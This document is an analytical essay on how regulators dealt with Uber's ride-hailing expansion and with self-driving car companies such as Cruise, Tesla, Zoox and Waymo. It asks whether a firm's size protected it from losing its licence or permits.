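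Once it had established its authority, the CPUC (2013) created a legal category that the companies could accept, the "transportation network company", and set 28 rules for it. A company must hold a state licence, train its drivers, check their criminal records, inspect their cars and carry at least $1 million of insurance per incident, a stricter requirement than limousines faced. But it can add as many cars as it likes and set its own fares, neither of which a taxi company could usually do. Flores and Rayle (2017), in *How cities use regulation for innovation*, think the business would have been almost impossible to run at a profit under the existing taxi or limousine rules. Uber had welcomed the draft two months earlier in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013).

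Both sides therefore made concessions. The companies accepted a licence and duties that they had said did not apply to them, and the state gave up limits on numbers and prices that would have stopped the companies from growing.

Flores and Rayle, who interviewed 27 regulators, politicians, company leaders and taxi representatives, attribute California's decision mainly to two officials. San Francisco's mayor, Ed Lee, shielded the companies from the city's transport agency and steered the matter to the state. There the CPUC's president, Michael Peevey, led the work on the new category and overrode the enforcement staff who had issued the stop orders. Both men wanted San Francisco to welcome technology firms, and both knew how bad its taxis were. In a 2001 test, researchers phoned for 588 cabs and 237 arrived. Flores Dewey and Rayle add that the companies' lobbying operation was still fairly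 undeveloped in 2012 and 2013.

Most of ride-hailing's growth came after California adopted its regulations. By 2014 a quarter of San Francisco residents were using the services at least once a month, and by July 2015 similar regulations had spread to 22 states. Uber's size did not lead California to adopt its rules, though the rules may well have helped Uber become too big to ban elsewhere.

### Enforcing a condition against a bigger Uber

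The CPUC could soon test its new licence, which required a yearly report on requests for accessible vehicles, rides accepted and refused in each zip code, and accidents and complaints involving drivers. When the first reports fell due in September 2014, Uber's Californian subsidiary, Rasier-CA, left out some of the required information. The company argued that part of it was a trade secret and that the demand violated its constitutional rights.

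In its *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (January 2016), the CPUC rejected those arguments and fined Rasier-CA about $7.6 million. It also ordered that the company be suspended if it did not pay within 30 days. Uber had finished supplying the missing data in August 2015, while the case was still open.

The fine was trivial for a company that investors valued at around $50 billion. The suspension is more interesting because Uber could avoid it by paying. In the previous section's worked example, the regulator could only revoke or do nothing after bad news, and the firm had no chance to respond. If the firm can end a suspension quickly by complying, the regulator can threaten one without expecting to strand many passengers. A large firm also loses more revenue each day its service is down, so when compliance is cheap, the firm's size may even give the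 regulator more leverage.

This works only if complying costs the firm much less than losing the licence. A company will hand over a spreadsheet to keep its business in California, but it will not accept a condition that would end that business, such as a taxi permit for every part-time driver. In that case the regulator must again choose between actually shutting the company down and doing nothing.

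A 2024 dispute fell somewhere between the two. The CPUC required fingerprint checks for drivers who carry unaccompanied minors. Uber announced that it would suspend its small California service for teenagers rather than accept the checks, said the new rules left it no choice, and asked users to write to the commission. Edelman, a long-standing critic of Uber, points out in *Teen Safety, Uber's Protests, and the Democratic Process* that a competitor already used such checks and that Uber had known of the regulator's doubts for almost a year.

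### New York's two caps

New York's taxi commission applied its existing rules for "black cars" to Uber instead of banning the company or letting it operate freely. *Regulators can determine the degree of disruption* (Occhiuto, 2025) describes these rules as far stricter than the new ones in San Francisco and Chicago. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing fleets to 1% a year while the city studied congestion. In March of that year Uber already had 14,088 black cars in the city, compared with 13,587 licensed yellow taxis.

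Uber added a "De Blasio" tab to its app, with a button for sending complaints to the city. Governor Andrew Cuomo opposed the cap, Uber agreed to share data for the congestion study, and the mayor dropped the plan. In Kellogg Insight's *How Uber Took Manhattan* (2017), Bradley Tusk, who advised Uber on the campaign, said New York was one of the company's most important markets. He said it was also a global centre of finance and media, so other cities would be more likely to restrict Uber if it lost there than if it won. He thought Airbnb had lost in New York and that copycat bills had followed around the world.

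In 2018 the city council passed a cap after all, freezing most new licences for app-based cars, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. It also provided for minimum driver pay. The firms were much larger than in 2015, when the first attempt failed, which suggests that size alone did not protect them.

By then, the price of a taxi medallion, the permit a yellow cab needs, had fallen from about $1.3 million in 2014 to around $250,000 in 2016, and owners who had borrowed to buy one were in serious trouble. Drivers for the apps were complaining about their earnings. Cohen (2018) observed that many other cities that had put few obstacles in Uber's way were now also trying to rein it in.

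The design of a cap probably helped as well. A cap lets current riders keep their service and protects existing drivers, who are more numerous in a larger fleet, from new competition. So some of the people who would have fought a ban had a reason to favor a cap, and a regulator that can no longer remove a firm may still be able to stop it from growing. But a cap also protects the big companies from new competitors.

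### Austin votes no, and Texas overrules it

Austin also wanted ride-hailing drivers to go through fingerprint-based checks. In 2016, Uber and Lyft paid for a referendum campaign to replace the city's rules with a version they preferred. They heavily outspent their opponents but lost, and both companies stopped operating in the city within days.

Austin is useful evidence because a popular service disappeared, which seldom happens. Smaller apps that accepted the fingerprint rule entered the market, and the city kept the rule. Voters had voted against the companies while the service was still available, which suggests that a large user base does not guarantee many votes.

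The companies got around the city's rules by turning to the state. In 2017 the Texas legislature replaced local ride-hailing rules with state rules that left out the fingerprint requirement, and Uber and Lyft returned. *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by the workers' rights group NELP, traces the tactic of overriding cities through state law to the tobacco industry and the National Rifle Association.

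When a state overrides a city's rules, different politicians have to worry about users. Austin residents are a small part of the Texas electorate, and a legislator from elsewhere in the state has little reason to defend the city's fingerprint rule. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter's study of Uber's battles in cities, state legislatures and courts, found that most of the bills won more than 70% support in both parties. In the states, ordinary lobbying of politicians who were already sympathetic may have mattered more than pressure from passengers.

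Los Angeles had seen a milder version in 2013. In June, the city's transport department sent cease-and-desist letters to Uber, Lyft and Sidecar, although the state had already authorized them to operate (Auto Rental News, *Los Angeles Car-Sharing Companies Receive Cease-and-Desist Order*, 2013). A new mayor took office soon afterwards and, according to LAist, welcomed the state's proposed rules.

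### London refuses twice

London offers the closest example of a regulator trying to revoke the licence of a company that had already grown large. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licenses private-hire operators and must judge whether each is "fit and proper". In 2017 it decided that Uber was not, and refused to renew its licence. Its reasons included how Uber reported serious crimes, how it obtained drivers' medical and criminal-record checks, and how it explained Greyball, software the company had used elsewhere to hide its cars from officials.

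More than 600,000 people signed a petition to save Uber's service. The company appealed, and the law let it keep operating until the court decided.

By the time the appeal came to court in 2018, Uber accepted that the authority had been right to refuse the licence on the evidence it had then, and asked the magistrate to judge the company as it now was. It had started reporting possible crimes to the police itself, limited drivers' hours, set up a telephone line and appointed independent directors to its British board. The court gave it a much shorter licence than the standard one, with conditions that included regular independent reports on its compliance.

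Transport for London refused Uber a licence again in 2019, after finding that a flaw in Uber's systems let unauthorized people put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers, who were then travelling without valid insurance. Uber again kept operating while it appealed. It tightened its identity checks, and in 2020 a magistrate found it fit and proper despite its past failings and granted another short licence. In 2022 Transport for London itself granted a longer one.

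London looks more like a conditional licence that worked, at least on safety checks and management, than a failed revocation, even though Uber's cars never left the road. Transport for London got Uber to make changes it had not made before the first refusal, despite the firm's enormous following. Short licences also meant that Uber had to keep showing that it should be licensed, instead of waiting for the regulator to build a case against it.

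The photograph problem complicates that verdict. People were driving passengers under other people's identities at a time when Uber was expected to be following the rules carefully. The regulator caught the problem, as close supervision is meant to do, but the prospect of losing its licence had not led Uber to prevent it.

The right to operate during an appeal probably made it easier for Transport for London to refuse Uber a licence, because passengers would not lose the service immediately and a court would make the final decision. The same right made refusal less threatening to Uber, which had good reason to expect another chance if it fixed the fault. Nobody learned whether the authority or the courts would have shut Uber down if the company had refused to change.

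### Petitions as a political tool

Signing a petition takes seconds and the signer gives up nothing, and the company can show the request to every customer at the moment they want a car. An elected mayor may still see the total as a warning, but a magistrate deciding whether a company is fit and proper has no reason to. In London, Uber's changes answered the regulator's complaints, which the 600,000 signatures could not do.

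Some petitions deserve even less weight. Edelman recalls that in 2015 Uber delivered eight boxes of supposed petitions to regulators in St. Louis, but the boxes contained only bottles of water. Edelman also objects more generally that Uber tells its users very little about the rule it wants them to oppose. In 2024, for example, it asked them to tell the commission if rides for teenagers were important to their families, when the question was which checks the drivers should pass.

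Kang, in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, defends the strategy as a kind of referendum. Taxi rules had protected existing companies for decades with little public attention, and by launching anyway Uber forced governments to find out what people thought of the rules. The defence has some merit, particularly in a city where most cabs ordered by phone never came. But it works best for costs and benefits that fall on passengers. A pedestrian hit by an uninsured car may not use the app, and so has no way to register an opinion through it.

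Kang adds that a service's popularity helps only against officials who answer to voters. It does not deter a competitor with the right to sue. American courts mostly dismissed such suits by taxi companies, but similar suits succeeded in Germany.

### Countries that stopped the service early

Uber entered Germany in January 2013 with a limousine service in Berlin that caused no trouble. By April 2014 it had added UberPop, the European equivalent of UberX, with unlicensed drivers in private cars. Local taxi companies went to court immediately. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, reports that a Hamburg injunction came within days of UberPop's July launch there, a court granted a nationwide injunction in September, and a Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015. Taxi firms also organized sting operations against drivers, who risked very large fines.

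The speed mattered because ride-hailing improves as it grows. More drivers mean shorter waits, which bring more passengers, who attract more drivers. In Germany the taxi firms' lawsuits kept drivers away, so even in Munich passengers waited a long time, and Uber never gained many customers who would miss it. Thelen said in a lecture in South Africa that governments have to act quickly, because once Uber has a large and loyal set of customers, "no politician wants to be the one to take away consumer accessibility" (reported in STIAS 2019).

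*Regulating Uber* offers a more complicated explanation than speed. Thelen interviewed the interest groups involved and coded 631 newspaper articles from the United States, Germany and Sweden by the issue in dispute and the parties involved. The taxi industry appeared in 58% of the German articles and 23% of the American ones. German taxi companies had national associations that could fight one case for the whole country, whereas in the United States Uber could play one city or state against another. German courts also treated the matter as a technical legal question, which gave users little to campaign about. Both countries had regulated taxis heavily before Uber arrived, so the strictness of the old rules cannot explain why only the United States gave way.

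Sweden's experience suggests that regulation can work even when it doesn't come early. The country had already deregulated its taxi market, so Uber built up a stronger position there than in Germany, but the government was still able to set terms. One Stockholm taxi company even welcomed Uber as a push towards better technology. The conflict was mostly about tax, with taxi operators, unions and the tax authorities all arguing that Uber drivers had to pay their share like everyone else. UberPop ended, and UberX continued under adjusted rules.

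Hungary and Denmark also held out. Hungary passed a law in 2016 that let the authorities block unlicensed dispatch apps, and Uber left. It left Denmark in 2017, when a new taxi law required equipment such as taximeters. Neither was an important market, so Uber lost little by leaving and the governments had fewer users to disappoint. Uber eventually returned to both countries by working with licensed taxi companies, and in Germany it also came to rely on licensed drivers.

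These governments eventually let Uber operate, but only with licensed drivers. Uber was able to run a version of its business under rules it had first tried to avoid, though presumably with fewer cars and higher costs.

### How Uber bought time in Poland

If early enforcement prevents a firm from growing, delaying enforcement should help it grow. In *Stalling the State*, Mazur and Serafin (2022) studied such delays in Poland using court records, parliamentary debates, and observation of drivers' trials in Cracow in 2016 and 2017.

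Uber registered its Polish company as an advertising intermediary and a few weeks later as a business consultancy, which left officials arguing over which rules applied. When Cracow ran sting operations, Uber deactivated the inspectors' apps and blocked their credit cards, so the city had to order new cards. Uber advised drivers to reject fines, which sent each case to court, and paid for their lawyers. One of these lawyers asked the court to write to Uber for proof that the driver had received the fare. Uber replied that its Polish company only did advertising, and the request delayed the case by several weeks.

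In 2017 Poland's infrastructure ministry proposed a law that would impose new duties on intermediaries, allow apps to be blocked and let cities require drivers to pass an exam. Uber responded by citing its more than one million Polish users. In April 2019 parliament passed a weaker version, without the exam in big cities. Uber complied in September 2020, after a pandemic law had extended the deadline. The company claimed 350,000 users in late 2016 and 4.5 million in 2021.

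This is the best evidence in the ride-hailing cases that a firm can use delay to grow and then use its size to win softer rules, although Uber's drivers did end up needing licences. But Uber's size was not the only factor. Jarosław Gowin, a deputy prime minister who opposed the ministry's bill, had tried to deregulate taxis in 2012, before Uber arrived, and had failed after taxi drivers protested. He would presumably have opposed the bill even if Uber had had half as many users. The American ambassador also wrote to the infrastructure minister to oppose the law.

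### How often cities gave way, and why

In *Uber Über Regulation*, Tzur (2019) examined how far the interests of established groups could explain the responses of the 40 largest American cities to ride-hailing companies. Thirty-one of them (77.5%) approved the companies, and regulators rarely enforced the rules harshly even while the services were illegal. Established interest groups limited acceptance only somewhat.

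Tzur argues that the companies solved a problem that normally keeps consumers out of politics. Each passenger gains too little from cheaper rides to make attending a hearing worthwhile, while taxi owners have a great deal at stake and turn up. Uber organized the passengers, told them when to act and made acting almost effortless. Unlike the silent opponents in Coate and Morris's model, taxi owners lobbied too, but they lost in most large cities.

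Starting from a list of cities rather than a list of notorious disputes removes some of the bias towards memorable cases. But the 31 approvals may not be independent, because cities in one state can share a decision, as Los Angeles and San Francisco did. The approval rate also doesn't show how large the companies were when each city decided. A city that approved Uber in its first month and one that gave up after three years of resistance would both count as approvals, but only the second would support the claim that ride-hailing firms became too large to ban.

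Occhiuto, who studied New York, Chicago and San Francisco, thinks scale was decisive. In all three cities, regulators first tried to block Uber, but the company ignored them and grew, and officials who cared about re-election or their careers then did not want to risk looking hostile to it. This explanation fits New York in 2015 quite well but San Francisco badly, since the CPUC was already hesitating when Lyft had 200 drivers.

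Good service and the poor state of many American taxi fleets explain a lot of the demand for ride-hailing. But the quality of the service was partly a result of the legal fight. Waits were short in San Francisco because the authorities let drivers join freely, and long in Munich because taxi firms went to court. Since lenient regulation helped improve the service, good service cannot fully explain why regulators were lenient.

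Some officials wanted ride-hailing firms to operate, though accounts that focus on the companies tend to leave this out. Lee and Peevey in California and Gowin in Poland could all have hindered Uber and its rivals, but used their influence to help them. Their leniency is weak evidence that a firm's growth makes regulators afraid to act, because they would probably not have wanted to stop a small firm either.

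The Uber Files, leaked internal documents from 2013 to 2017 that the Guardian and other newspapers published in 2022, clarify how Uber saw its own strategy. In one message, a senior communications executive told a colleague that Uber sometimes had problems because it was simply illegal. The documents also describe a "kill switch" that cut office computers off from company data during raids. Both are hard to reconcile with Uber's public claim that it merely disagreed with regulators about how to classify a new technology. They fit the account in *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022), in which firms expand at every opportunity to build the power to change the rules. But executives who believed in this strategy also tried it in Germany, where it failed.

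The leak also supports the point about friendly officials. It records private contacts between Uber and Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister. Macron favoured the company within a largely hostile government, but France still banned UberPop.

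## What happened when self-driving car companies lost permits or never sought them?

In December 2016 Uber repeated its ride-hailing approach by carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. The state stopped it in about a week, whereas the CPUC had needed more than a year to settle terms with the ride-hailing companies.

California had written its testing rules before most of these companies put cars on the road, so nobody argued for long about whether a law applied. The industry is useful evidence because the state could clearly withdraw permission and some of the companies had spent billions.

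### Who licenses a driverless car

American law regulates the car and the driving separately. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for vehicles but does not approve models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards. NHTSA can investigate later and press for a recall, which may require only an over-the-air software update. If a vehicle cannot meet a standard, for instance because it has no steering wheel, its maker can ask NHTSA for an exemption.

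States decide who may drive, so they also decide whether software may drive. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the technology to the public. A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. It must keep its DMV permit in good standing to use its CPUC permit (CPUC, 2023), so either agency can stop a robotaxi service. Rules in other states vary widely, and Arizona required very little in 2016.

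### Uber moves to Arizona

Uber argued that it needed no permit because an employee sat behind the wheel of every car, ready to take over, which made the cars no more autonomous than a Tesla with driver assistance switched on. The DMV disagreed because Uber was testing technology meant to drive by itself, and because other companies doing the same had applied for permits without difficulty. When Uber kept testing, the DMV revoked the cars' registrations, so nobody could legally drive them on public roads, even with the software off.

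The DMV already controlled the registrations, so it did not have to write a rule or win a lawsuit before acting. It also risked little public backlash, because Uber had only a small test fleet and hardly anyone relied on it. A few months later Uber applied for the permit and got it.

By then most of the testing had moved to Arizona. Uber had trucked its cars there, and Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and criticized California for over-regulating. In March 2018 one of Uber's cars, driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. About a week later Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

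Arizona lost little by suspending one company's tests. No large group of passengers lost a service, and other developers kept testing there, so the state could still present itself as friendly to the industry. Ducey had publicly invited the company, and a politician in that position might otherwise be expected to defend the decision, as Justice Douglas would probably have predicted.

### Cruise wins approval to charge fares

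Cruise, founded in San Francisco in 2013, had far more money behind it. General Motors (GM) bought a controlling stake in 2016. In 2022 the CPUC gave Cruise the state's first permit to carry the public in cars with no driver. The permit covered 30 cars on selected streets, at no more than 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and only in reasonable weather.

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The companies could already offer these rides for free, so the vote's main effect was to let them run a commercial service. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favor, conceded that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

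San Francisco asked the CPUC to put the approvals on hold, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The city wanted the companies to meet safety requirements before they expanded (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023), but it had no power to impose them itself. The CPUC had approved unlimited growth before it had the evidence to judge the cars, on the understanding that the permits could still be withdrawn.

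The DMV started to use its power about a week after the vote, when a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. It asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, but ran over her before it stopped. The car then began to pull over with the woman still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). The police later considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

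Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had known and whom it had told. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Cruise (2024) filed their report with the CPUC. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the street. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity posted in an internal chat channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

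Cruise's executives had spent most of the night worrying about early news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the crash and did not mention the Nissan. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege" and asked for a clip that ended when the woman landed in front of the car. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no sign that regulators saw that version. The team decided to show officials a 45-second video of the whole event and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Nobody from Cruise told them that the car had dragged the woman.

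The DMV's account is harsher. Its officials wrote that the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency, which a DMV spokesperson identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA. Cruise disputed this account, and Quinn Emanuel's technicians could not determine which video the DMV had watched.

The evidence is mixed on whether Cruise tried to hide the dragging from the DMV. NHTSA had a copy of the full video within hours, and Cruise discussed the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport departments the same day. A company planning to hide it from the DMV would probably not have told four other agencies. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators.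 Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report with NHTSA that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000 for what a headline on AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) called lying about the crash.

The motive hardly mattered for the DMV's purposes. The agency's rules let it suspend a company that has misrepresented any safety information, and officials who depend on an operator's account cannot oversee its fleet if that account leaves out the worst part.

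### The suspension, and who paid for it

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 75 days after the CPUC's vote, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its main grounds were that the cars were unsafe, since one had moved with a person under it, and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise could request a hearing, but that would not delay the suspension. Its passengers lost the service immediately, whereas Uber had kept operating in London while it appealed.

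The California DMV set no time limit on Cruise's suspension and offered to reinstate the permits once the company had met the agency's requirements (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

Cruise then halted driverless service everywhere, recalled its cars and paid the injured woman $8 million, SFist (2024) reported. It also laid off a large part of its staff that December. Cruise's fine from the CPUC was far smaller than its payment to the woman. The company offered $75,000, and an administrative law judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the details. Cruise paid the larger sum, according to Claims Journal (2024). If fines had been California's only sanction, a company of that size could have treated them as a minor running cost.

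GM executives promised for more than a year that the robotaxis would return (Mathews, Fortune, 2024), but GM stopped funding them in December 2024. Shepardson and Eckert, in *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*, put GM's investment at more than $10 billion since 2016. The AP story carried by Michigan Public (2024) instead reported $2.4 billion invested and more than $10 billion in operating losses. By either count, very little of the money was recoverable.

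### Why $10 billion did not protect Cruise

Cruise is the strongest case against the claim that money already spent makes regulators timid. Billions had gone into the company, yet the California DMV suspended its permits within about three weeks of a single crash that was mainly another driver's fault.

Cruise had an enormous sunk cost but a very small installed base, the scale K in the earlier worked example. At its height it served San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*). It had driven five million miles in total, but the recall covered only 950 cars nationwide, and after the August cut no more than 150 could be on San Francisco's streets at once. Passengers could call an Uber instead, or a Waymo if they had access to it. Cruise's case therefore counts against the idea that spending protects a firm, but leaves open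 whether a large user base does.

When GM gave up on Cruise, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to build the business, and did not blame the regulator. But the competition was partly a result of the suspension, since Waymo kept growing in San Francisco while Cruise's driverless cars sat idle. GM might also have closed Cruise without any crash, because the losses were large and the other carmakers developing self-driving cars were dropping out too. It seems that the DMV took away Cruise's lead and that GM decided the remaining business was not worth the cost.

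The losses fell mainly on GM's shareholders and Cruise's employees, which probably made the DMV's decision easier. GM could survive writing off Cruise, and California officials had no particular duty to protect a Detroit carmaker's investors.

### Tesla's cars needed no self-driving permit

Tesla could sell its driving software to the public without any of the California DMV's self-driving permits, and it reached a far larger fleet. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving steer, brake and change speed, but Tesla tells drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over, so California treats the software as driver assistance. One generation of the onboard computer that runs it is in roughly 4 million cars, according to an Electrek story summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Some of those owners may never have used the more advanced features, so the figure is only a rough guide to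 the installed base.

Uber had made the same argument about human supervision in 2016, and it had failed. Tesla's success need not be explained by its larger size, because the DMV had a legal reason to treat the two companies differently. Uber was testing a system that it intended to run without anyone at the wheel, while Tesla was selling one that required a driver, even though the name Full Self-Driving suggested otherwise.

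Federal regulators had authority over Tesla's cars but used a milder remedy. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to ensure that drivers paid attention. Tesla updated the software, and owners kept using Autopilot. A few months later NHTSA linked driver misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes and opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. This kind of recall lets a regulator change a product in millions of cars without taking it away from anyone, but it is a rather weak remedy when the repair doesn't work.

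California's main case against Tesla was about advertising. The DMV also licenses companies to make and sell cars, and in November 2023 it filed accusations against both of Tesla's licences, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. It said the marketing was misleading because the cars could not drive themselves, either when it filed or when the advertisements ran. Tesla had not needed self-driving permits for the same reason.

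An administrative law judge agreed in November 2025 and proposed suspending the licences. The next month, the DMV adopted the finding but softened the penalty, permanently setting aside the suspension of the manufacturing licence (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had 60 days to stop using the word "Autopilot" or face a 30-day halt to its California sales. Tesla complied, and in February 2026 the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company would keep both licences.

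The threat worked, as the threatened suspension of Uber's subsidiary had in 2016, because complying cost little. It may even have been profitable. Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada rather than just renaming it, which steered owners towards Full Self-Driving. At about the same time, Tesla stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only as a $99 monthly subscription. The case took more than two years, and the software stayed in use.

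The DMV spared the factory, where thousands of people worked, and limited its remaining threat to sales. That is consistent with a regulator avoiding the most disruptive penalty, but it is weak evidence that Tesla's size protected the company. The DMV was enforcing a rule about wording, and a month without sales would not have affected the cars people already owned.

### Tesla's own robotaxis

Tesla does need permission in some states once it removes the driver, and it has adjusted its service to each state's rules. In 2025 it launched a robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat, when Texas required no special permit. In the San Francisco area, where it would have needed permits from the DMV to operate without a driver, it offered rides with a human driving.

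The driverless business is still small. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports that Tesla has driven one million miles without supervision and that Waymo leads it by 200 million. *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026) describes tests in Austin of the Cybercab, a Tesla with no steering wheel. It also describes new federal rules that could make such cars easier to deploy.

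Nevada gave robotaxi companies advance permission to run large fleets. On 19 August 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) reported that Tesla could run ten cars in Las Vegas, at no more than 45 mph and without airport pickups. The next day, the state transportation authority's commissioners voted unanimously to authorize up to 5,000 Tesla robotaxis in the first year of the company's permit, subject to conditions. Waymo and a third company, Aviari, got up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Waymo had far more driverless experience than Tesla, so the limits do not seem to reflect each company's record.

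A cap is still useful because the regulator then knows roughly how large a fleet it might have to stop. But a cap of 5,000 vehicles does little to keep the threat of revocation credible if a much smaller fleet would already be hard to remove.

### Zoox certifies its own vehicle

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, but the federal standards were written for cars that have both. In 2022 Zoox certified that the vehicle met those standards instead of asking for an exemption before putting it on public roads. NHTSA opened an investigation into the certification the following year.

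In August 2025 NHTSA closed its investigation of Zoox and granted the company an exemption to demonstrate its vehicle on public roads. Zoox agreed to stop claiming that the vehicle met the standards. NHTSA had first opened its exemption programme to American-built vehicles earlier that year, so it changed the rules and then exempted a company that had already gone ahead under the old ones.

Launching first probably doesn't explain Zoox's success, because the company had only a small fleet and few riders, and NHTSA could have kept its vehicles off the road without upsetting many people. Federal officials wanted American companies to develop driverless cars and regarded rules written for human drivers as an obstacle. Like California's friendliest officials in the early years of ride-hailing, they would probably have wanted to help a company of any size.

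### Waymo grows, and California restricts it

By 2026 Waymo was closer than any other self-driving car company to being too big to ban. In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day, according to CPUC data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). By that month it was running commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each area, but *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

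Waymo had run into trouble several times. In December 2025 it recalled its software after a federal investigation into cars that had driven past stopped school buses. On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into construction zones on California freeways. The DMV imposed restrictions, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, a figure that Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) takes from Ars Technica. Regulators still allowed the company to grow, and the CPUC (2026) approved a further application from Waymo on 14 August.

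The fix failed on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and a video of it spread online. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that a DMV spokesperson called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the fault.

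The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped its paid freeway rides in every market the same day. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes the company as saying the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. Before the pause, it offered freeway service in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

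The DMV restricted the largest operator in the state over incidents in which nobody was hurt, so it hardly seems afraid of a popular company. But it chose a measure that most riders would barely notice. The cars kept running on city streets, and a passenger going from San Francisco to the airport had a slower trip or called a human driver. In the terms of the worked example, the DMV removed the part of the service with the most harm per ride and caused very little disruption.

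New state rules gave the DMV broader data and enforcement powers in April 2026. The rules also let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, and a company that ignores such an order may face permit restrictions or a suspension, Sierra Daily News reports. A regulator that can impose small penalties will act more readily than one that has to choose between a warning letter and a shutdown. The danger is that it keeps imposing small penalties instead of suspending a permit. Waymo had already gone through one round of restrictions and repairs by November, and nobody knows how many more it would take before the DMV suspended the whole service.

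A full suspension would be much more disruptive now than Cruise's was, although human-driven services could provide many of the 51,000 daily rides. It would not leave people without an essential service, as closing a hospital or power station would.

### Fleet size, conduct or severity of harm?

| Company | Size at the time | Harm | Conduct towards the regulator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, California, 2016 | Small test fleet | No injuries | Refused to apply for a permit | Lost its registrations in about a week |
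| Uber, Arizona, 2018 | Test fleet | One death | On good terms with the governor | Testing suspended |
| Cruise, 2023 | About 950 cars | One severe injury | Did not disclose the dragging | Driverless permits suspended |
| Zoox, 2025 | Small fleet | No injuries at issue | Certified itself, then withdrew the claim | Exemption granted |
| Tesla, 2023–26 | Millions of cars | Fatal crashes | Fought the marketing case, then complied | Recalls; kept its licences |
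| Waymo, 2026 | 1.5 million rides a month in California | No injuries in the freeway incidents | Made repairs that failed | Barred from freeways, kept city service |

Severity of harm by itself explains little about which companies faced restrictions. Uber lost its vehicle registrations before it had hurt anyone, Waymo lost access to freeways without an injury, and Tesla kept its software on the road after a series of deaths. Tesla's fleet also covers far more miles, so a fair comparison would use harm per mile, but even that would be difficult because Tesla's drivers share the driving with the software.

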